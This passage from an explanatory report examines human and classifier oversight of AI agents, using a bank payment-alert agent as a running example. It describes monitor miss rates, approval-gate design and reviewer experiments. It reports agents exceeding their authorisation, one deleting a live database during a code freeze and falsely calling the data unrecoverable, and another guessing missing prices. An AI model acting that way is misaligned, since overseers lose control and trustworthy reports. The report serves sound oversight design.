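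When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Anthropic tested the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, on three sets of actions. An action is "overeager" if the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

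| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

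The 17% is a rough figure, based on about nine misses out of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. It may understate the miss rate because Anthropic also used those 52 actions to tune the first stage. The set also contains no harmful actions that everybody overlooked, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. Miss rates can be much higher on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81%.

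Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, down from 12%, and that auto mode had stopped more dangerous commands than paid human testers. The classifier is now designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

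OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and denied seven. In a separate test, it caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees".

### When harmful actions are rare

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but most actions are safe, so even a low rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful and auto mode's March error rates apply:

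| | Harmful actions | Safe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 17 | 40 | 57 |
| Allowed | 3 | 9,940 | 9,943 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail stops, is 83%. But only 17 of the 57 alerts are real, or about 29%. In general, the share of real alerts is

h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f),

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. If only two of the 10,000 actions were harmful, about 4% of the alerts would be real. With the first stage alone and 20 harmful actions, the classifier would catch 19 but also stop about 850 safe ones.

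After a false alarm, Claude Code usually just has to make another attempt, but at the bank a false alarm could delay a customer's payment. If the payment-alert agent takes 2,000 actions a day, these rates would produce about eight false alarms a day and let through three harmful actions every five days. The bank would have to measure its own rates, because Anthropic's come from programming work.

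The three harmful actions that get through are hard to find because they trigger no alert. The bank would have to review a random sample of about 6,300 of the 9,943 allowed actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the most serious harms, it's better not to rely on the classifier. A precondition can block any release that lacks a completed sanctions check, and the bank can give the agent credentials that don't let it change a beneficiary's account number.

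## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Guardrails let some harmful actions through, so the bank may want a person to decide on the most serious actions. An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person to approve or refuse a proposed action. Gates delay customers and take up staff time, and reviewers miss errors too, so the bank has to choose which actions justify one.

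### Where a person can step in

| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a plan | Work towards the wrong goal or in the wrong systems | The agent may change its steps once it has the tools' results |
| Approval of each step | Any single harmful step | Reviewers get many requests, most of them trivial |
| Approval of the final result | A harmful last action, such as a wrong release | Earlier steps may already have done harm |
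| Review of a sample afterwards | Repeats of the same mistake | The first mistake has already happened, and the sample may miss rare ones |
| Monitoring with the power to stop | Harm that builds up over many actions | An action may take effect before anyone can react |

If the payment-alert agent needed approval for each step, every alert would produce four requests: three for lookups and one for the final release or hold. At 2,000 alerts a day, analysts would get 8,000 requests, and 6,000 of them would be to read data that the agent's account can already read. If analysts approve only the final action, they get 2,000 requests a day and can see all the evidence at once. This works because the lookups change nothing. An agent that emails customers along the way would need approval before sending those emails.

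Approving a plan suits long tasks with a clear scope, such as closing a list of 300 dormant accounts. The approval should lapse if the agent changes the plan. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by tying each approval to one revision of the plan.

Reviewing a sample shows how often the agent makes mistakes, but it can't bring a payment back. If 1% of the unreviewed releases are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Monitoring can prevent losses only if there is time to act. An analyst could stop an agent that has begun to release far more payments than usual, but not a single £48,000 transfer that leaves within seconds.

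### Choosing the gates

Five questions help the bank decide whether an action needs a gate:

- Reversibility: can the bank undo the action, and how quickly?
- Size of loss: how much could one mistake cost?
- Effect on outsiders: does the action reach customers or other companies?
- Novelty: has the agent handled cases like this before?
- Uncertainty: is evidence missing, or do repeated runs disagree?

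The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* sorts actions by consequence and reversibility. An agent may read files and edit its own working copy without asking. It needs approval of the exact action before it sends an email or publishes a grade. Deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure.

The bank might apply the five questions to the payment-alert agent like this, with invented amounts:

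| Action | Main considerations | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the profile, sanctions list or risk score | Changes nothing | Log only |
| Hold a payment for up to two hours | Reversible, but delays the customer | No approval; an analyst gets a notice and can lift the hold |
| Release up to £1,000 to a beneficiary the customer has paid before | Small loss, familiar case | Daily limit, and review of a sample |
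| Release £48,000 to a new beneficiary | Large, new and hard to recall | One analyst approves |
| Release more than £250,000 | One mistake could be very costly | Two analysts approve |
| Release any amount when repeated runs disagree | Uncertain | One analyst approves |
| Email the customer about the alert | Nobody can unsend it, and it could warn a fraudster | One analyst approves the exact text |
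| Change a beneficiary's account number | Not part of the agent's job | No gate, because the agent's account can't do it |

Ordinary software should apply these rules to the payment record, because an agent that decides when to ask for approval may not ask when it is wrong. The software should also add up related payments. Otherwise a fraudster could get one small payment to a new beneficiary approved and then send £48,000 in 50 payments of £960.

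### Tying the approval to an exact action

The software must carry out exactly the action that the analyst approved. For the £48,000 payment, the gate could ensure this in six steps:

1. Prepare: ordinary software turns the agent's tool call into a complete action, with the payment number, amount, and beneficiary's legal name and account number. It adds the conditions that must hold, such as no match on the current sanctions list. No money moves yet.
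2. Show: the analyst sees this action next to the tool results that support it. The software builds the screen from the prepared action, not from the agent's summary.
3. Bind: the software computes a digest, which is a hash of the action and its conditions. The approval contains the digest, the analyst's verified identity, an expiry time and a random number that the software accepts only once. In UT Austin's example, an approval expires after 15 minutes.
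4. Recheck: just before sending, the software computes the digest again and tests the conditions against live data. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.
5. Execute once: the software marks the approval as used, and then sends the payment.
6. Store a receipt: the audit trail gets the action, the approval, the results of the recheck and the payment system's own reference. The agent's report that it made the payment is not enough.

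*HGC* (2026) describes a design in which each approved action gets a record that permits one attempt to send it. Immediately before sending the request, a process must permanently use up this permission, and only that process may send it. If a server stalls while handling a payment, a second server takes over, and the first then recovers, both have a valid approval but only one can make the payment.

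If the server crashes after using up the permission, the bank doesn't know whether the payment went out. It should check the payment system instead of sending the request again.

An approved action can also have effects that nobody approved. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has approval to mark an invoice as paid, but a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after a change, also adds a notification. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the update provisionally, compares every resulting change with the approval, and cancels all the changes if they differ from it. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct update through and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers tried.

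This works for databases that can hold changes back. The bank can't provisionally send money to another bank, so for payments it can only check the result afterwards and stop the agent from continuing if the result is wrong or unknown.

### Approvals that are vague or out of date

An analyst who approves "resolve alert 20417" hasn't decided whether the agent may release the payment, email the customer or do both. UT Austin gives the example of an agent told to "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent decides only while running whose grades to change, what to change them to and whom to notify, so nobody can check those choices beforehand.

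The lecture also covers a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent wrongly reported that the records were unrecoverable. The freeze was only a written instruction, the agent had working credentials for the live system, and no person saw the exact command before it ran.

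A poorly designed approval screen can make an exact action look vague. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, advises showing users exactly what an action will do, including all its arguments. But the guide's sample code for expense approvals uses placeholders that set the amount on the approval card to 0 and the requester to "user", and its approve button records every approver as "admin". If a developer copied the code unchanged, the real amount would appear only in the description, and an auditor couldn't tell who had approved the expense.

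Analysts may also approve only part of a request. Suppose the agent proposes to release two payments, and the analyst approves one for £48,000 and refuses the other, for £12,000. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a duty to complete the first payment and a separate duty never to make the second. Releasing the £12,000 and then recalling it would still break the second duty. The software therefore has to track both decisions until the run ends.

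Data can change while a request waits, or between the approval and the action. In the invoice example, the company might block the supplier after someone approves the payment. The amount and account number would be the same, so a digest of those details alone would still match. The software would catch the change only if it checked the supplier's status again.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in agents that read something in one step and rely on it in a later one. The study's remedies, which included rewriting prompts and monitoring for changes, reduced the share of runs with such flaws only from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The bank can do better for conditions it can list in advance, especially if the payment system checks them and releases the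 money in a single operation.

Long waits make the recheck more important. Cloudflare's software can keep a request open for months. In one of its approval methods, the agent's code starts again after the approval and reuses the stored results of its earlier calls instead of repeating them. The result of a sanctions check made before the wait may therefore be out of date.

The bank also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. UT Austin warns developers never to treat a reviewer's absence as permission. For the payment-alert agent, this means the payment stays on hold, so the bank should escalate much sooner than in Cloudflare's example.

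### Where companies place people

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed agent developers between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Eighty-six of the survey responses concerned agents in production or pilot use, but many respondents skipped questions.

Among the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before it needs input from a user, and 47% said at most four. That input may be an approval or an answer to the agent's question. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, similarly define a human checkpoint as a pause for permission, clarification or other input.

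Of 31 respondents to another question, about how teams make sure their agent's output is good, 74% said that people check it and 52% selected a language model as a judge. Pan and colleagues conclude that these teams rely primarily on human evaluation. But respondents could select several methods, so the answers show that human checks are common, not that they are the main safeguard.

The interviews give a better idea of what people do. In one company, an agent recommends how to fix a system failure and engineers carry out the fix. Six teams allow their agents only to read data. Some teams have a model score each output. They send low-scoring outputs to experts and also check a random sample of high-scoring ones, which can reveal mistakes the model missed.

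The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and agents have become more capable since 2025. Claude Code, for example, now leaves most approvals to a classifier. So the survey is better evidence of how companies started using agents than of how many steps an agent can safely take today.

### How much review a reliability target requires

Two agents that are right equally often may need different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence. Under the policy they evaluated, answers below a confidence threshold go to a clinician. The reliability of the agent and clinicians together is

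R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up correct.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the 76% target. No clinician reviewed any of the answers. The researchers assumed in the main analysis that reviewers get 90% of cases right.

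| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Cases sent to review, if reviewers are right 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Claude Sonnet 5 because its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Claude Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct answer about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4.

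The assumed accuracy of reviewers matters even more than the choice of agent. If reviewers are right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the share of GPT-5.4's cases that need review rises by 30 percentage points. A bank that hasn't measured its reviewers' accuracy therefore can't calculate how many cases they need to see.

The share of cases that need review rises quickly with the accuracy target. At 76% accuracy, almost a quarter of the results may still be wrong. To reach 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of cases. No agent could exceed 90%, because the reviewers were right only 90% of the time.

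Comparisons at a single target are also rough, because some agents state only a few different levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and it met the target only when every case was reviewed. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its mistakes. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary.

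A confidence threshold can't replace the fixed gates, because it misses mistakes that the agent makes confidently, such as a sanctions search under the wrong name.

### How many reviewers the bank needs

The number of reviewers is

requests per day × minutes per review / minutes each reviewer has per day.

If a careful review of a payment alert takes five minutes, an analyst who spends six hours a day on reviews can handle 72 alerts, so the bank needs 28 analysts for 2,000 alerts. The earlier estimate of 21 was based on analysts reviewing for all eight hours of their working day, which left no time for breaks, meetings or calls to customers.

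The table applies the review shares from Chatrath and colleagues' test to the bank's 2,000 alerts. That test used medical records, so the figures only illustrate the scale for payment alerts.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Requests per day | Reviewers needed | Time per request with only four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 28 | 43 seconds |
| 68.8% | 1,376 | 20 | 1 minute 3 seconds |
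| 41.6% | 832 | 12 | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 39.2% | 784 | 11 | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| 29.6% | 592 | 9 | 2 minutes 26 seconds |

These are averages, and requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose half of the 592 requests come in between 9 and 11 a.m. Nine reviewers can handle 216 in those two hours, which leaves 80 waiting, so a request that arrives at 11 waits about 45 minutes. The bank would need 13 reviewers during the peak to avoid a queue. It also has to employ more people than the table shows, to cover holidays and illness.

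If the bank has only four reviewers, they can carefully review 288 requests a day, or about 14% of the alerts. If it leaves the gate as it is, the reviewers have to hurry or the queue grows. It can instead limit the gate to the most serious payments, keep the others on hold for longer, or let the agent do less. In systems with many agents, the number of requests can grow much faster than the staff, and Reid and colleagues list as one risk of these systems that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

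Hurried approvals look the same as careful ones in an audit trail that contains only the decision and the analyst's name, so the bank should also record how long each review took. If reviews typically take 40 seconds when they should take five minutes, the bank has a staffing problem, even if every payment has an approval.

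## What experiments show about people who review agents

An approval gate prevents harm only if reviewers reject the wrong actions. In controlled experiments published in 2026, overall catch rates ranged from 14% to 76%. None of these experiments used payment alerts, so the bank can't adopt any of the figures as its own, but the differences between them suggest which conditions help or hinder reviewers.

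### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest experiment produced the lowest catch rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

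The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
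| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone blocked 937 commands and let 116 through. If a person had reviewed only those 116, they would have blocked six more, bringing the total to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, so a human check after it would have added even less than their low catch rate suggests.

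The testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

These figures have several weaknesses. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment where they had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read more closely. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful, or made them assume that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the dangerous command, so the decline may partly reflect differences between people with long and short sessions. It also gives no false alarm rate for this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results in a post announcing that auto mode would become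 the default. These weaknesses make the exact numbers doubtful, but their effect would have to be very large to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

### How people approve in everyday use

According to the same post, users of Claude Code in ordinary use approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about them, although they may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer a different approach.

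Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this habit to actual failures. User review was part of the problem in 105 of the 290 failure reports it analyses. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever code the script contains.

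Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

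### Defects that pass the automatic tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that reviewers had to look for, unlike a dangerous command, which is visible on the screen. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each worked through six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three, with a coding agent writing the code. In each round, one result was correct, one failed the automatic checks, and one had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

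Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but got no evidence of the defect | 5 |
| Got evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
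| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In all but six cases, then, participants did more than the instructions required, but their checks often couldn't have found the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. The example provided didn't reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

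Participants rarely knew that they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. But these ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks, because someone who generally gave high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than someone who gave low ones. If the bank's approval form asks analysts whether they are confident, an auditor will learn very little from the answers.

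The share of defects fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant, and they recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%. Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three tasks. This feedback, practice or both may have helped, but the study had no group without feedback for comparison.

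A visible failure seems to have made people more alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

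The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects. Results also depended on how hard the defects were to find. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another, so a different set of tasks could have produced a very different average.

### What the approval screen contains

The best catch rate comes from an experiment that changed what reviewers could see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Only the file's history shows that it contains the raw rows, which the user told the agent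 not to send.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Everyone then decided on 12 requests, half of which were malicious. Each row of the table adds something to the one before:

| Screen | Forbidden requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
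| Exact inputs of the tool call | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instructions and a full log in order of time | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to make the consequence clear | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's restriction word for word and the exact action. It then shows the combined effect in plain terms, which is that the auditor would receive an attachment containing raw invoice rows, and links to the log entries that support this. The screen leaves the reviewer to decide whether the action breaks the user's instructions.

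Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the further gain from arranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers with either screen wrongly approved seven of 30 requests.

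Real reviewers would have a harder job than the participants did. Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. All the statements of consequences were true, whereas in practice software has to work out the consequences. In a separate test with 120 violations, the researchers' own software detected 107, reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six, and missed seven. A reviewer would get no warning about those seven. Hossain and colleagues note that someone still needs to test whether people notice when a statement of consequences is wrong.

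For the £48,000 payment, a screen like this could show the analyst that the agent had searched the sanctions list only for "Norvale Trading" and that the money would go to a company with a different legal name. Both facts are already in the trace, but an analyst reading it from top to bottom has to connect them.

### When a clearer summary adds only confidence

Better presentation doesn't always help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

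In the first study, participants worked with the agent on everyday tasks. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is rough. Participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most.

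The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Each participant judged four answers with it and four with the standard interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

The results imply that this small gain came from accepting more correct answers rather than from finding more errors. Participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They rejected two correct answers with the standard interface and none with the new one.

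When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, neither estimate is precise, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The interface put one next to each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even when the trace was wrong.

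This may explain why the results differ from those of Hossain and colleagues. Their screens showed facts from a record the agent couldn't influence and left the verdict to the reviewer. A bank that puts a green tick next to "sanctions check complete" would be giving its analysts a verdict, and in the £48,000 case the tick would be misleading.

### Approving everything or approving less

Human approval also did fairly well in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's bank transactions.

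One group decided on every action. A second decided only on the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven unnecessary ones. Participants in a third group first set their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | Actions flagged by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
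| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unnecessary actions approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who were asked to approve every action still let 94.1% of the necessary ones through, so they didn't simply refuse a lot. They spent 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action. The descriptions were in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved, which probably helped them decide quickly.

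Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter with the ones that remained, so the bank shouldn't assume that analysts will examine each payment more critically if they have fewer to review.

The participants' own rules gave the weakest protection because 114 of the 140 rules only told the assistant to ask. Participants then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions it asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group. The assistant also asked for permission to take 56 actions that participants had said, before the simulation, it should never take, and they approved 24 of them. This group saw a different selection of requests from the other groups, so the experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

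Some of the "wrong" approvals were arguably reasonable. The first group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time, but approved a public post saying the user was travelling only 21% of the time. If the call is excluded, the share of unnecessary actions the group blocked rises from 60% to 68%. The money and data were also imaginary, and nobody supervised the assistant for more than one session.

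In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a browser. According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

### Warnings, forced reasoning and second reviewers

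A company can also try to make its reviewers more alert. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people who used agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails. Each agent's information, memory or tools had been tampered with. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure".

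| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder next to every response | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the task when an output looks suspicious | 25.0% |

Interrupting people with an alert helped, but three-quarters still did not notice a problem. The alert worked best where participants could easily check the output. For cover letters, the share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert, and for web searches from 9.8% to 50%. For travel bookings, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An alert on a payment would therefore be more useful if the analyst could resolve it with one search than if they had to read the customer's whole history.

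Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the problem often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was well protected. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the percentages are best used to rank the results, not as exact figures.

The evidence for forced reasoning is even weaker. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

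People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. A second analysis, adjusting for the task and for participants' habits of thinking, linked the question about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so bank analysts who could choose between the two might pick the less effective one.

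None of these experiments tested a second reviewer, which the bank requires for payments above £250,000. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the benefit may be smaller than it seems. Suppose half of all errors are as hard to find as their hardest defect, which 8% of participants fixed, and half are as easy as their easiest, which 75% fixed. One reviewer would catch 41.5% of errors on average. Two reviewers working independently would catch 15% of the hard errors and 94% of the easy ones, or about 55% overall. If every error were equally difficult and each reviewer still caught 41.5%, the two would catch 66%. The second reviewer mostly finds errors that the first also finds, and the benefit shrinks further if either relies on the other to be careful.

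### Why the catch rates differ

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defect in code | One task in three | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Wrong answer from web research | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Action beyond the task | Seven actions in 18 | 60% |
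| Hossain and colleagues | Forbidden request | Half of the requests | 45–76%, depending on the screen |

The catch rate is lowest where errors were rarest, but these experiments also differ in other ways.

The experiments differ in whether reviewing was the participants' main job. It was in the last three experiments in the table, but in Anthropic's, people were trying to get through coding work and the prompts interrupted them. Li and colleagues also gave people a task to complete, and didn't ask them to look for problems until afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and that current systems do little to support the supervision. Their paper contains no experiment, but its argument fits this pattern. An analyst who only reviews payment alerts is closer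 to the participants in the last three experiments, while a loan officer who uses the lending agent to clear a backlog is closer to Anthropic's testers.

Making an error visible also helps, but reviewers still have to look at the right information and recognise what is wrong with it. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command in front of them and approved it anyway. In the programming experiment, people had to create the evidence themselves, and in five cases they had it on the screen but didn't recognise what it meant.

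Expertise can help reviewers, but the evidence is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Li and colleagues found no advantage for experts. With the notice at the start, 6.8% of technical experts noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of other users. They suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output and took its process for granted. Knowledge probably helps most when reviewers can use it to decide what to test. For example, knowing that sanctions lists often use legal names gives an analyst a reason to question a search for "Norvale Trading", which knowing only how agents work may not.

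More time also helps only if reviewers use it well, so long review times in the bank's records don't prove that anyone checked the right thing. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but the longer time includes the repair. In the experiment with four approval screens, people with the best-arranged facts decided faster than people with the full log and did at least as well.

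The earlier estimates of how many cases need review, from a test with medical records, assumed reviewers are right 90% or 80% of the time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants using the best screen were right 80.8% of the time, and in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants were right at most 77.1% of the time. None of the participants were clinicians or bank analysts, but 80% looks like the safer assumption until the bank has its own figures, even though it means more review.

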